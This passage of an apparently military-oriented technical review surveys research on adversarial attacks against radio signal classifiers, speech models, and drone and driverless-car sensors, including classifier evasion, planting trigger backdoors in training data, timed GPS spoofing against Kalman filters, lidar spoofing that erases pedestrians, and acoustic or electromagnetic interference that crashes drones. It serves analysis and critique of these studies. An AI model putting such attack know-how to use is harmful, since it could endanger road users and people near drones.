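Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations, including their limited computing resources and their use of only one type of attack. They still suspect that making patches reliable across a wide range of real conditions would be very difficult, even with far greater resources. The Australian results don't contradict this, because nobody tried those patterns on another street or against another detector. The wrapped Peugeot was tested against detectors that the wrap had not been designed to fool, and most of them still detected the car.

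To hide a truck at a depot, an army could film the site with its own drone and prepare a pattern for that site, much as the Australian team did. It would still have to guess the opponent's detector and flight height. For a moving truck, whose background changes every few minutes, the sceptical reading of the Jeep trial is the better guide.

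## Experiments on radio classifiers, simulated and over the air

A third party can attack a radio classifier by transmitting a weak extra signal, so that the listener's receiver picks up a mixture and its model mislabels it. A sender can instead alter its own transmission so that the listener's model mislabels it but the sender's partner can still read it. In *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) add an attacker with direct access to the samples inside the listener's equipment. Such attacks show the worst that can happen to a classifier, but outsiders seldom have this access, which requires breaking into the receiver first.

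The third party may be the sender's ally. Flowers and colleagues suggest that one transmitter could cover several small radios that have no power to spare.

### What reaches the receiver

A receiver never records exactly what a transmitter sent. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, describe the received signal as

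r = Hₜx + Hₐδ + n

Here x is the wanted signal, δ is the injected noise, and n is the ordinary random noise at the receiver. Hₜ and Hₐ are the channels, which describe how the signals from the sender and the attacker change on their way to the receiver. Each channel multiplies every sample of its signal by a number that changes the sample's strength and phase. Without an attack, the middle term is zero.

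If the sender shapes its own signal, the change travels with the message through the same channel:

r = Hₜ(x + δ) + n

The change then stays aligned with the signal, and the sender doesn't need to know about a second path. But the sender's partner receives the change too.

Engineers compare powers in decibels (dB). A difference of 0 dB means equal power, 10 dB means ten times the power and 20 dB means a hundred times. Suppose the noise at the receiver has a power of 1 unit. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the wanted signal has a power of 10. At a perturbation-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the injected signal has a power of 1, a tenth of the wanted signal's. Power is proportional to the square of a wave's amplitude, so the injected wave has about a third of the wanted wave's amplitude (√0.1 ≈ 0.32).

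Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) introduced the perturbation-to-noise ratio in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* and regard an injected signal no stronger than the noise as nearly imperceptible. This standard favors the attacker, because at a ratio of 0 dB the injected signal doubles the unwanted power at the receiver, and equipment that monitors its noise level could detect the increase.

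### Injected noise in simulations

Sadeghi and Larsson attacked a small neural network that sorts signals into eleven modulation types. They used a public collection of 220,000 computer-generated recordings, each 128 samples long, with signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 18 dB. For each recording, their program tried a gradient step towards every wrong label and kept the one that needed the least power. In the case worked above, the classifier was wrong every time. Random noise of the same power caused far fewer errors.

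For this attack, the attacker must know the exact samples in the receiver, including its random noise, and the injected signal must arrive unaltered by a channel. Hameed, György and Gündüz (2020) call such an attack impractical in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* and use it only as an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve.

Sadeghi and Larsson also computed a single fixed signal to work on any transmission. They calculated gradients for a small random set of recordings and took the direction these had most in common. At a tenth of the wanted signal's power, the fixed signal cut the classifier's accuracy by about half. It worked nearly as well when they computed it on a different network and shifted it by a random amount in time. This threat is more realistic because the attacker can prepare the signal in advance, although in the experiment the signal still reached the receiver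 undistorted.

Other teams attacked the same network design using the same recordings. In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, Zhang (not the Zhang of the RAND report), Krunz and Ditzler (2024) used a plain one-step gradient attack. In the worked case, the classifier still got about 40% of signals right, compared with 0% under Sadeghi and Larsson's attack. Zhang's team attributes the difference to the search for the least power.

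Noise may also explain part of the difference. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler added noise on the path between attacker and listener. Flowers and colleagues used the same one-step method without added noise, again with a tenth of the signal's power, and accuracy fell below the 9% expected from guessing. They also added noise to one attacked signal that used BPSK, a simple modulation with two phases. Once the noise had half the power of the injected signal, the classifier was right again on average. This recovery didn't occur for all modulations, so receiver noise isn't a reliable defense.

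### How distance, phase and timing weaken an attack

Kim and colleagues repeated the attack over a simulated channel in which the signal faded at random. At low power, the attack that ignored the channel barely reduced the classifier's accuracy. An attacker who knew the channel exactly and compensated for it reduced accuracy much more.

Knowing the channel helped the attacker more than knowing the transmission. An attacker who knew the channel exactly did more damage with a fixed signal, based on 40 earlier recordings, than attackers who knew the transmission exactly but only the channel's general statistics. When the attacker also had to guess the network's design, the attack did about as badly as the one that ignored the channel, even at high power.

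Kim and colleagues simulated two receivers with separate channels and found that an attack compensated for one channel had no effect on the other receiver. A single signal could fool both, but only if the attacker knew both channels. An attacker who didn't know about a listener's second site would therefore probably fail there, and the listener could compare the labels from the two sites.

Phase explains much of this. At 2.4 GHz, a frequency that Wi-Fi uses, the wave is 12.5 cm long. If the path from attacker to listener grows by half a wavelength, about 6 cm, the injected wave arrives with its sign reversed. In the linear model used earlier to explain gradients, every small change would then help the classifier. An attacker can estimate the channel to a receiver that also transmits, since a radio path is much the same in both directions, but a receiver that gathers intelligence usually transmits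 nothing, so the attacker can't estimate its channel this way.

An attack can also fail when the attacker misjudges its distance from the listener. In *Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust*, Sinha and Soysal first gave a simulated attacker complete knowledge of the channel at every moment. The attacker could raise its power to make up for distance, so the attack worked about equally well at 10, 20 and 100 units. They then gave the attacker only the statistics of the fading and an assumed distance of 10 units. When the listener was at 20 or 100 units instead, the attack failed at perturbation-to-noise ratios of 0 dB or below.

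In Sinha and Soysal's simulation, received power is normally inversely proportional to distance raised to the power of 2.7, so doubling the distance cuts received power by a factor of about 6.5, and a tenfold increase cuts it by a factor of about 500. They conclude that attacks are likely to fail without a precise estimate of distance, which is true if the attacker underestimates the distance. An attacker who overestimates it delivers too much power, which should make the attack more effective but also easier to notice.

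Timing matters most for attacks tailored to one transmission. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler found that a one-sample delay greatly weakened an attack on a protocol classifier. At 20 million samples a second, a sample lasts 50 nanoseconds, and a radio wave travels 15 metres in that time. Moving the listener 15 metres further from the attacker, while keeping it the same distance from the sender, would therefore cause that delay. Delayed attacks still harmed the protocol classifier more than random noise of equal power did. On the modulation recordings, a weak attack was no more effective than noise once the delay exceeded ten samples.

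Sadeghi and Larsson's fixed signal avoids this problem, at least in their test. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler doubt that fixed signals tolerate a delay shorter than the classifier's window of samples, but they tested only tailored attacks. Sadeghi and Larsson tested such delays by moving samples from the end of the signal to its start, which corresponds to an attacker repeating the signal without a pause.

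Receivers also make errors when they estimate where a signal starts and what its centre frequency is. Flowers and colleagues simulated both errors for a sender that shapes its own signal. When the injected part had about 6% of the signal's power, a timing error of four samples raised the listener's accuracy by 20%, and a frequency error of 0.1% of the sampling rate raised it by about 10%. The sender can't correct for these errors in advance because the listener makes them by accident.

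Several of these papers describe their attacks as over-the-air, but the channels were simulated. Amplifiers and filters in real equipment would add distortion, which would probably weaken the attacks, since nearly every realistic feature that researchers have added so far has done so.

### A sender that disguises its own signal

Hameed and colleagues studied a sender that tries to disguise its modulation from an eavesdropper. Without knowing the modulation, the eavesdropper would struggle to recover the bits or to design jamming that suits the signal. The sender's partner uses an ordinary receiver and knows nothing about the disguise.

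The simulation used eight modulations and a listener whose network identified the modulation correctly almost 90% of the time on clear signals. The sender changed each block of 128 samples by an amount equal to about 7% of its energy. This substantially reduced the listener's accuracy when the signal was clear, whereas a random change of the same size made little difference. When the signal was much weaker than the noise, the sender's change had hardly any effect, but the listener's accuracy was already low.

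The added wave can cause bit errors at the partner's end, depending on how tightly the modulation packs its symbols. A receiver reads a symbol by finding the nearest permitted combination of strength and phase, so the wave causes an error if it pushes the symbol past the halfway point to its neighbour. The table gives the smallest injected power that can do this without noise, assuming that the symbols have an average power of 1 and the sender spreads the change evenly over them.

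| Modulation | Permitted symbols | Distance to the halfway point | Injected power needed, as a share of the signal's |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 2 | 1.00 | 100% |
| QPSK | 4 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 8-PSK | 8 | 0.38 | 15% |
| 16-QAM | 16 | 0.32 | 10% |
| 64-QAM | 64 | 0.15 | 2.4% |

The simulations fit this calculation well. In one test by Hameed and colleagues, BPSK and QPSK had no bit errors even with changes several times larger than 7%, while 64-QAM had many. Flowers and colleagues found that 8-PSK had errors even in a noiseless channel once the injected power reached about 16%. About one bit in six was wrong with 16-QAM when the injected power was 40%.

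A sender can restore reliability in two ways, the first of which is to transmit with more power. For BPSK, Flowers and colleagues found that an injected share of 16% required about 1.6 times the transmitted power to keep the partner's error rate unchanged. At that share, a listener with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB still recognised the modulation 20% of the time. Cutting that to almost zero required an injected share of 40% and about 2.5 times the power.

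The second is a stronger error-correcting code. Hameed and colleagues first used a code that sends three bits for every two bits of message, then one that sends four bits for every two. With the stronger code and a disguise computed to avoid bit errors, even 64-QAM had no errors on clear signals, but each message took a third longer to send than with the first code.

Better training also helps the listener, and the disguise had looked strong partly because the listener's first network was poorly trained. Hameed and colleagues retrained the network on signals at 21 noise levels instead of one, and it recognised about 95% of undisguised signals. When they presented the clearest signals first and gradually added noisier ones, it was right more than 60% of the time even against the idealised attack, which assumes the attacker knows the receiver's noise. The retrained network also saw about twenty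 times as much data, so the variety of noise levels may not explain all of the improvement.

Flowers and colleagues point out that a sender may do better with ordinary methods when the listener already receives a weak signal. Lower power or a directional antenna would weaken that signal further, and a directional antenna can do so without harming the partner's reception. Neither method depends on which model the listener uses.

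### Telling Wi-Fi from LTE and 5G

In *Application of adversarial machine learning in protocol and modulation misclassification*, Krunz, Zhang and Ditzler (2022) explain that older methods identified a protocol by looking for repeating structures unique to it. These methods fail when protocols are too similar. LTE, for instance, repeats a short piece of each symbol for a length of time that 5G also allows. A neural network can learn subtler differences and identify the protocol without decoding the signal.

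In their later paper, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler simulated all three protocols and trained four networks to identify the protocol from 512 signal samples. The three recurrent networks, which process the samples in order, were right about 91% of the time. The convolutional network, which detects short patterns, reached 97%. The table shows how one-step attacks with less than a tenth of the signal's power affected a recurrent network.

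| What the attacker knew about the network | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything | 12.8% |
| The design and settings, but not the trained parameters | 19.7% |
| Not even the type of network | 48.4% |

Guessing among three protocols would be right 33% of the time. The attack pushed the classifier's accuracy below that level when the attacker had full knowledge, but not when the attacker didn't know the type of network. Even without that knowledge, the attacker appears to have had the same training data. A slower attack, which searches step by step for the smallest change that alters the label, cut accuracy to 8.1% with full knowledge. It lost much of its advantage over the first attack when the attacker didn't know the exact network.

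Of the four networks, the convolutional one was the most accurate on clean signals and the least accurate under stronger attacks, so a buyer who tested them only on clean signals would have picked it. Flowers and colleagues found a similar pattern in modulation classification. Networks that examined longer stretches of signal were more accurate without an attack but less accurate under a strong one, because a longer stretch also lets in more of the attacker's energy.

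The clean scores may be unreliable. The researchers cut the simulated signals into windows that advanced by one sample at a time, so neighbouring windows shared 511 of their 512 samples. Unless they took the training and test windows from separate stretches of signal, they tested the networks on near-copies of the training data. If the 5,000 windows for each protocol came from one continuous signal, they cover well under a millisecond. Each protocol also had only one configuration, with BPSK for Wi-Fi, 64-QAM for LTE and QPSK for 5G, so the networks may have learned those settings as well as the protocols. A network that has learned such narrow cues may be easier to fool than one trained on months of real traffic.

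The attack did more damage than continuous random noise even with 300 of the 512 injected samples missing, so an attacker doesn't have to transmit all the time. This matters because a third-party attacker has to hear the start of a transmission before responding, and so always misses the first part.

### Recorded speech and a real radio link

The RAND researchers who ran the Jeep trial also tested attacks on speech models. Someone intercepting conversations might use one model to transcribe them and another to identify the speaker. The researchers computed small changes to recordings to disrupt transcription, then gave the altered recordings to a speaker-identification model. They also tried two cruder changes.

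| Recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82% |
| With the computed change | 70% |
| With static | 56% |
| At a lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate did the most damage and requires no knowledge of any model, while the computed change did the least. A recording can hold only frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so a lower rate removes the highest parts of the voice. People can usually still follow the conversation, as they do on the telephone.

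The advantage may not last. A listener who expects radio-quality speech can train a model on it, and the 32% would then probably rise.

The researchers also sent audio by radio, but the radio link alone made even the unaltered recordings unusable for transcription. The test therefore couldn't show whether the computed change had survived transmission. Testing an attack this way first requires a model that works on clean signals after transmission, and then a comparison with random noise of equal power.

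### Triggers planted in training data

An attacker who can alter the training data may not need to compute anything during transmission. The attacker adds a small, distinctive change, called a trigger, to some training recordings and gives them the label the attacker wants. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label, so the attacker can later get the label by sending a signal that contains the trigger. Ordinary tests won't reveal the problem because the model behaves normally on other signals. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that did this to a modulation classifier, using slight phase shifts as the trigger.

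Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 recordings, and an attacker shifts the phase of 300 of them by the same angle and labels them "Wi-Fi". If a model trained on the recordings learns to associate that shift with the label, a military transmitter could later shift its own phase by the same angle and be labeled "Wi-Fi". Getting one particular wrong answer is the hardest problem for a sender that wants to pass as civilian, and this attack would solve it.

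The channel also changes the phase. At 2.4 GHz, moving the transmitter by 3 cm can shift the phase at the receiver by nearly 90 degrees. If the trigger were a fixed phase angle, the channel would often erase it and would sometimes produce it by accident in signals from other transmitters. A trigger that changes the phase in a set pattern from sample to sample should survive better, because the channel usually shifts neighbouring samples by nearly the same amount. Success on stored recordings is therefore weak evidence that a trigger will work over the air, unless the test includes a changing channel.

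The attacker's other obstacle is getting access to the training data, and public collections are one way to do so. Sadeghi and Larsson, Kim and colleagues, Flowers and colleagues, Sinha and Soysal, and Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler all used the same downloadable set of modulation recordings, so a single altered copy could affect many laboratories. Developers who adapt a large pretrained radio model, as *RFPrompt* (2026) does, also inherit whatever its original training data contained.

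Armies are also exposed because they train classifiers on recordings of their opponents' signals. An opponent that knows it is being recorded can choose what to transmit, but it can't normally choose how the recordings are labelled. If the army's analysts correctly label them as military, a trigger in the signals would teach the model to recognise the opponent more easily.

### Military traffic with a civilian label

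None of these experiments tried to make a classifier label a military transmission as civilian, though others, published or secret, may have. The signals were generic modulations, civilian protocols and, in one case, aircraft beacons. Most of the experiments counted any wrong label as a success. Even the attacks that Sadeghi and Larsson, and Kim and colleagues, call targeted try all ten wrong labels and keep the easiest, so they don't measure how hard it is to produce a label chosen in advance.

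A classifier whose only possible answers are Wi-Fi, 4G and 5G will give a military data link one of those labels even without an attack. A convincing test would therefore use a classifier that normally recognises the military signal. It would show that, after a real transmission, the classifier gives a chosen civilian label while the intended recipient can still read the message.

One civilian label may not be enough, because a listener can examine a transmission at four levels.

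| Level | What the listener infers | What may still expose a military sender |
|---|---|---|
| Modulation | How the signal encodes bits | Civilian and military systems can share a modulation but differ in protocol |
| Protocol | Which kind of system sent it | The hardware may match a known military radio |
| Individual transmitter | Which device sent it | The device may not behave like a civilian one |
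| Traffic pattern | Who transmits when, how often and for how long | The transmissions may come from an unlikely place |

Most of the research concerns modulation, and errors there are the least useful to a sender that wants to look civilian. Flowers and colleagues found that classifiers tend to mistake a signal's modulation for another in the same family. Mistaking 16-QAM for 64-QAM, for example, does not make the signal look more civilian. The experiments on protocol classifiers come closer to testing whether a sender can pass as civilian, but they used only civilian labels.

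*Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning* (Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues, 2020) tested attacks on networks that identify individual transmitters, using recordings of 500 Wi-Fi devices and 500 aircraft that broadcast their positions. Slight manufacturing flaws leave a pattern in each device's signal, which a network can learn to recognise. One attack passes a readable signal through a filter so that the network attributes it to another device. The filter has to work on many messages and under many channel conditions, which makes it more practical than a change tailored to one recording.

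Restuccia and colleagues report that their attacks cut the accuracy of these networks and a modulation classifier by up to a factor of three. The attacker had full access to the network, including its parameters. Imitating a chosen device is still the closest of these experiments to imitating a civilian, because the attacker needs one particular output from the classifier and the message has to remain readable.

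A small change to the samples can't disguise the traffic pattern. Suppose a transmitter passes as a mobile phone at the first three levels but sends a short burst every two seconds all night, stops transmitting whenever a drone approaches, and moves along a forest track with six similar transmitters. An analyst could identify it from timing and movement alone. To hide the pattern, the unit would have to change its routine or send dummy messages.

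A much simpler way to get a civilian label is to use civilian equipment. A soldier's message sent from an ordinary phone is an LTE or 5G signal, so the classifier labels it correctly and retraining won't help. The sender also doesn't need to know anything about the listener's model. However, this can raise the legal question of feigned civilian status, and it exposes the unit to the weaknesses of a civilian network.

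### Shared bands as the nearest test

Bands that military and civilian users share offer the closest existing test. Krunz and colleagues describe the Citizens Broadband Radio Service in the United States, which lets commercial users into a band around 3.5 GHz where federal users, including naval radar, have priority. Commercial networks may transmit only where they won't interfere with the radar, so sensors have to recognise it amid commercial signals. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler mention separating LTE from radar in this band as a use for signal classifiers, but they didn't attack a classifier trained for it.

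A wrong label here has measurable consequences. If a sensor mistakes radar for LTE, the commercial network may keep transmitting and interfere with the ship. If it mistakes LTE for radar, the network may give up channels unnecessarily. An attacker might want either error, and would have an advantage in distance that the simulations above don't show. The ship may be tens of kilometres offshore, while the attacker can stand close to a coastal sensor, so even a weak transmitter's signal could reach the sensor with a useful fraction of the radar's received power.

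The comparison with a battlefield has limits. A naval radar sends strong, short pulses that look very different from LTE, and its crew isn't trying to hide it from the sensor. The sensors also stand at fixed sites, which would give an attacker time to measure distances. A failed attack under these conditions would be good evidence that a military signal is hard to pass off as civilian, but a successful one would be weaker evidence that the attack would fool a moving receiver whose position the attacker doesn't know.

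### Why a civilian label doesn't hide a position

Flowers and colleagues describe a sequence in which a listener's equipment first detects energy in the spectrum, then isolates the signal in time and frequency, and then runs the classifier. The detected energy is enough to locate the transmitter, whatever label the classifier gives the signal.

Receivers can locate a transmitter without using its modulation or protocol. Two receivers with directional antennas can each measure a bearing, and the transmitter lies near where the bearings cross. At 10 km, a one-degree error in a bearing shifts the line by about 175 metres. Receivers can also compare arrival times. If a signal reaches one receiver a microsecond before another, the transmitter is 300 metres closer to the first, and a third receiver narrows the position further.

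Disguising a signal can make its transmitter easier to find. The BPSK sender needed 2.5 times the power to keep its intended receiver's error rate unchanged, so a listener could detect it from about 1.6 times as far away in open space. If a third party injects the noise, the listener has a second transmitter to locate.

The label affects what happens after detection. In a city with thousands of phones and routers, analysts can't investigate every transmitter, and they may give low priority to one labelled as civilian. In an empty forest, a new Wi-Fi signal would attract attention because of its location.

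## Laboratory tests of selective jamming against drones and driverless vehicles

Injected noise can change how a listener labels a signal, and interference can also disrupt the sensors and radio links that a drone or driverless car needs to navigate. Selective jamming disrupts only some of these sensors and links, so that the vehicle keeps operating on misleading inputs. Researchers have tested such attacks on civilian cars, robots, drones and components, often only in software or on a workbench.

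An attacker can target particular sensors, moments or messages. For example, the attacker might disrupt a drone's satellite receiver but leave its camera alone. The attacker can also wait until the vehicle is least able to correct an error, such as when a drone crosses a snowfield and its camera detects no landmarks. In a network, the attacker can block some transmissions, such as position updates, and let the rest through. Many of the tests below feed a sensor false data instead of blocking it, which is strictly spoofing, but the attacker still chooses which inputs to corrupt and when.

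### Why losing one sensor can be worse than losing all of them

Suppose a drone gets its position from a satellite receiver with a typical error of 2 metres and from a camera with a typical error of 4 metres. If it weights each source by the inverse square of its error, the receiver gets 80% of the weight and the camera gets 20%. If the drone then matches the camera image to the wrong crossroads on its map, and the camera position is 50 metres off, the combined estimate shifts by 0.2 × 50 = 10 metres. If an attacker jams the satellite signal, the camera gets all the weight, and the same mistake shifts the estimate by 50 metres.

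The jamming also prevents the software from detecting the camera's error by comparing the two sensors. When both work, the expected spread of the difference between them is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 metres. A disagreement of 50 metres is far beyond the usual limit of three times the spread, so the software would detect that one of the sensors was wrong, though not which. With only the camera, the software's calculated error rises from 1.8 metres to just 4, although the drone is 50 metres from its estimated position. The drone's inertial sensors might reveal a sudden jump of that size, but probably not an error that builds up slowly.

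If the attacker jams both sensors, the drone has to rely on its inertial sensors, and the software can calculate that its position estimate is becoming less certain. Designers usually program a fallback for this, such as an emergency landing. The mission fails, but the drone avoids flying to the wrong place on a bad position estimate that its software treats as reliable.

This reasoning assumes that the fallback works. In *CONFUSENSE*, Erba, Castellanos and colleagues tested a fallback in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source flight program. They interrupted a simulated drone's inertial readings for one second in three ways and repeated each test 11 times.

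| What the flight software received | Outcome in every flight | Average time to fallback | Average time to crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last reading, repeated | Emergency landing | 5.0 seconds | – |
| A constant false value | Crash despite the fallback | 1.2 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| Nothing | Crash with no fallback | – | 4.2 seconds |

Here the complete loss of data was at least as harmful as false data. The software updated its estimate of the drone's motion only when new inertial readings arrived, so the loss also stopped the process that should have raised the alarm. A fallback is therefore reliable only if it doesn't depend on the sensor that has failed. The third case was slightly artificial, because the researchers had to slow the readings drastically; stopping them would have stopped the simulation too.

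Erba and colleagues also suspended the inertial sensor of a small real drone as it hovered, and it crashed. But they triggered such a change remotely only in a workbench test, from 10 centimetres away. The effect depended on the sensor. Of four models they tested on real flight controllers, one stopped sending data, two reported constant false values, and one did some of each. One of the constant values made a controller lying still on a table calculate that it was flipping over. So an attacker who doesn't know which sensor a drone carries can't predict what the drone will do.

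### False satellite signals at the right moment

A driverless car must know its position to within centimetres to stay in its lane. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied the positioning software of Baidu Apollo, which combines satellite, inertial and laser-scanner readings. Apollo is already used for driverless taxis in China. The researchers did not attack a moving car, but replayed recordings of six real drives with altered satellite positions.

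The researchers first calculated how far an attacker could move the car's estimated position at different points in a recording. In 71% of cases, even the best attack moved it by less than 50 centimetres. A car has to be off by more than 90 centimetres to leave the road and by 2.4 metres to end up in the oncoming lane, so the other sensors usually gave enough protection. But a few attacks moved the estimate by more than 2 metres, all at times when the software's position estimate was relatively uncertain.

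The software uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the car's position from its inertial sensors and corrects the prediction with each new reading. In one dimension, if the prediction has a typical error of p and the reading a typical error of r, the filter moves its estimate towards the reading by this share of the difference between them:

K = p² / (p² + r²)

It commonly rejects a reading if the difference d is too large to be chance:

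d² / (p² + r²) > 3.84

Suppose a satellite reading normally has an error of 5 centimetres.

| | Confident filter | Unsure filter |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the prediction | 5 cm | 20 cm |
| Largest difference the filter accepts | 14 cm | 40 cm |
| Share of the difference it applies | 50% | 94% |
| Largest shift from one false reading | 7 cm | 38 cm |

After a shift of 7 centimetres, a correct reading from the laser scanner still falls within the filter's limit and pulls the estimate back. After a shift of 38 centimetres, the filter's estimated uncertainty is low again because it has just used a reading that it treats as precise. If the laser scanner is also accurate to 5 centimetres, its correct reading is far outside the limit, and the filter rejects it as an error. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over, in which the false signal becomes the dominant source and the error can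 then grow exponentially.

The attack waits for such a period and then quickly increases the false offset. Given up to two minutes, it put the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts on every recording, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. It took less than 35 seconds on average. These figures use the settings that worked best for each recording, which an attacker wouldn't know. With settings chosen in advance from trial runs, the average success rate was 84.2% for putting the car off the road and 80.7% for putting it into the oncoming lane.

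The attacker also has to follow the car closely and measure its position precisely. This is possible on a road, where the attacker's car can carry the same sensors as the victim's, but it is much harder with a drone several hundred metres up.

Small drones may be easier to mislead in other ways. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), they typically lack the spare sensors for thorough cross-checks, and skilled spoofers can evade the simple signal checks they use instead. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025), false readings moved a simulated drone's estimated position by 0.0003 degrees of latitude, about 33 metres, every three seconds. That is about 11 metres a second, a plausible speed for a drone.

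But the researchers inserted the false readings between the simulated sensors and the flight software, so the test doesn't show whether a real receiver would have accepted the signal. Erba and colleagues cite research that found it difficult in practice to take over a drone this way. The results are also limited to civilian satellite signals, which carry no authentication, and don't apply directly to the encrypted signals many military receivers use.

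### Objects removed from laser scans

A laser scanner, or lidar, times the reflections of its light pulses and records the surroundings as a cloud of points. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) sent false reflections that seemed to come from very close to the scanner. The scanner kept these in place of the real ones, and then it or the driving software discarded them as too close to be real. The obstacle disappeared from the point cloud before any recognition model received the data, so the attacker didn't need to know anything about the model.

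This attack can target a particular direction as well as a particular sensor. It could erase the points in a sector up to 45 degrees wide (about 7.7 metres across at a distance of 10 metres) while the rest of the scan looked normal. Software can easily detect a fault when a scanner returns no points at all, but an empty sector may just be open road.

In outdoor tests, the researchers removed pedestrians from scans at distances of up to 10 metres. With a car moving at 5 km/h, they removed 90% of an obstacle's points 92.7% of the time. They also tested three models that combine the scanner with a camera. Detection fell by 43% to 76%, so an undisturbed camera often didn't make up for the missing points. The collisions they report happened only in a simulator, with the attack working perfectly.

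In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a lidar scanner on a car driving at up to 60 km/h, starting from 110 metres away. By their count, earlier physical tests had reached at most 5 km/h and 15 metres. They set up their equipment beside a private road and tried to hide a pedestrian standing next to the lane, with four runs at each of six speeds.

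One of the attacked scanners uses pulse fingerprinting, which marks the scanner's pulses so that it can tell their reflections from other light. The table compares how often the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack and with an attack at 60 km/h, counting every successful attack as a miss.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Ordinary scanner: no attack → attack | Scanner with fingerprinting: no attack → attack |
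|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% → 100% | 0% → 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% → 100% | 0% → 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% → 100% | 30% → 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% → 100% | 47% → 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% → 96% | 51% → 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% → 85% | 50% → 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% → 85% | 68% → 27% |

The attack on the ordinary scanner clearly worked down to 20 metres, the car's braking distance at 60 km/h excluding reaction time. The evidence that it worked against a scanner with fingerprinting is weaker than the success rates suggest. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, and below 10 metres it missed the pedestrian less often under attack. Many of the apparent successes therefore seem to be the detector's ordinary errors. The researchers attribute the lower success at close range to their equipment sometimes failing to pick up the scanner's light.

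In a separate test, Sato and colleagues attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving program. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car. With it, the vehicle drove into the mock car at 5 km/h. A false wall also stopped the vehicle when it was travelling at 15 km/h. The first result is the best evidence that such an attack can cause a collision, but no test combined high speed with a vehicle under software control. Autoware found obstacles by grouping nearby points, without a trained network, so training a more robust model would not have addressed the cause.

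The high-speed tests also assumed a straight, flat road and a scanner at a known height. A drone can change height and direction at any time, which would make it much harder to keep a laser aimed at its scanner.

Some robots use a laser scanner to find their position by matching each scan to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack on this kind of positioning, against a robot travelling a long distance. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended such attacks to city streets and indoor spaces, where earlier ones often failed because the many walls and corners helped the software find the right match. Comparison with the robot's inertial sensors detected the attack. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used electromagnetic interference rather than lasers to manipulate a scanner's output. These results matter less for today's small drones, because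 few commercial models position themselves by building and matching maps (Jang, Cho and colleagues, 2023, *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels*).

Most tests measure only the effect on the sensor or the detector. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), a different group from the RAND team, surveyed 121 papers in *SoK*. They argue that an error matters only if it survives fusion, tracking and planning and changes how the vehicle moves. Their example is a false car meant to cause emergency braking. Creating one less than 5 metres ahead is difficult against modern scanners, but one further away may have the same effect if it seems to be moving into the vehicle's path, because the software predicts a collision. Later processing can therefore make an error worse as well as filter it out. Their analysis relies mainly on expert judgment, although they tested several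 of the attack routes they identified.

### Sound and electromagnetic interference

A drone's gyroscopes measure how fast it is turning, and its flight controller uses their readings to keep it level. The gyroscopes in small drones contain tiny vibrating parts that can resonate with sound. Son, Shin and colleagues played tones at 15 types of gyroscope from a speaker 10 centimetres away (*Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, 2015). Seven types resonated and gave false readings. The researchers then tested two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes, and one crashed in all 20 trials.

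Discover's *Sound Can Knock Drones Out of the Air* reports that Son and colleagues attached speakers directly to the drones and calculated, without testing, that a much louder source might work from about 40 metres. They left out military drones because they had no access to any. A later paper from the same laboratory, *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023), examined how the sound causes false readings and how a drone could recover.

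Jang and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker using this method has to find the right tone for each model of sensor, and that even cheap plastic shielding can block the sound. They instead used electromagnetic interference to disrupt the connection that carries sensor readings to the flight controller. This corrupted the gyroscope, accelerometer, compass and pressure readings all at once.

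In their simulation, a drone hovering at 5.61 metres hit the ground 1.07 seconds after the attack began, about as long as an object in free fall would take. They also attacked a real drone from 0.44 and 2.4 metres away while it was attached to a frame that let it hover and tilt. Its rotors spun erratically or stopped, and it could no longer stay level. In other tests, disrupting boards used in commercial drones took 47 and 98 times as much power as disrupting small hobby boards, so success against a home-made drone doesn't mean the attack would be practical against a commercial one. The researchers also report that the method can affect camera sensors, but they didn't test this on a drone in flight.

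The laboratory's web page *Restrictions on EMI attacks on commercial drones* explains why better tests are hard to run. Radio regulations confined the strongest interference to a shielded chamber, which also blocks satellite signals. One type of drone couldn't hover without those signals, and the other could do so only at a height of at least 15 metres. Jang and colleagues therefore used an antenna simulation to estimate what an attack from 100 metres would require. A field test would have needed government permission.

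These attacks disrupt only one group of sensors, but a drone can't stay in the air without usable inertial readings. Steering it somewhere else requires much finer control. Erba and colleagues designed a program that learns when to interrupt the inertial readings so that a drone drifts towards a chosen point. The program times the interruptions using the drone's exact position, orientation and motor speeds, which someone on the ground would struggle to measure.

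### Links within a swarm

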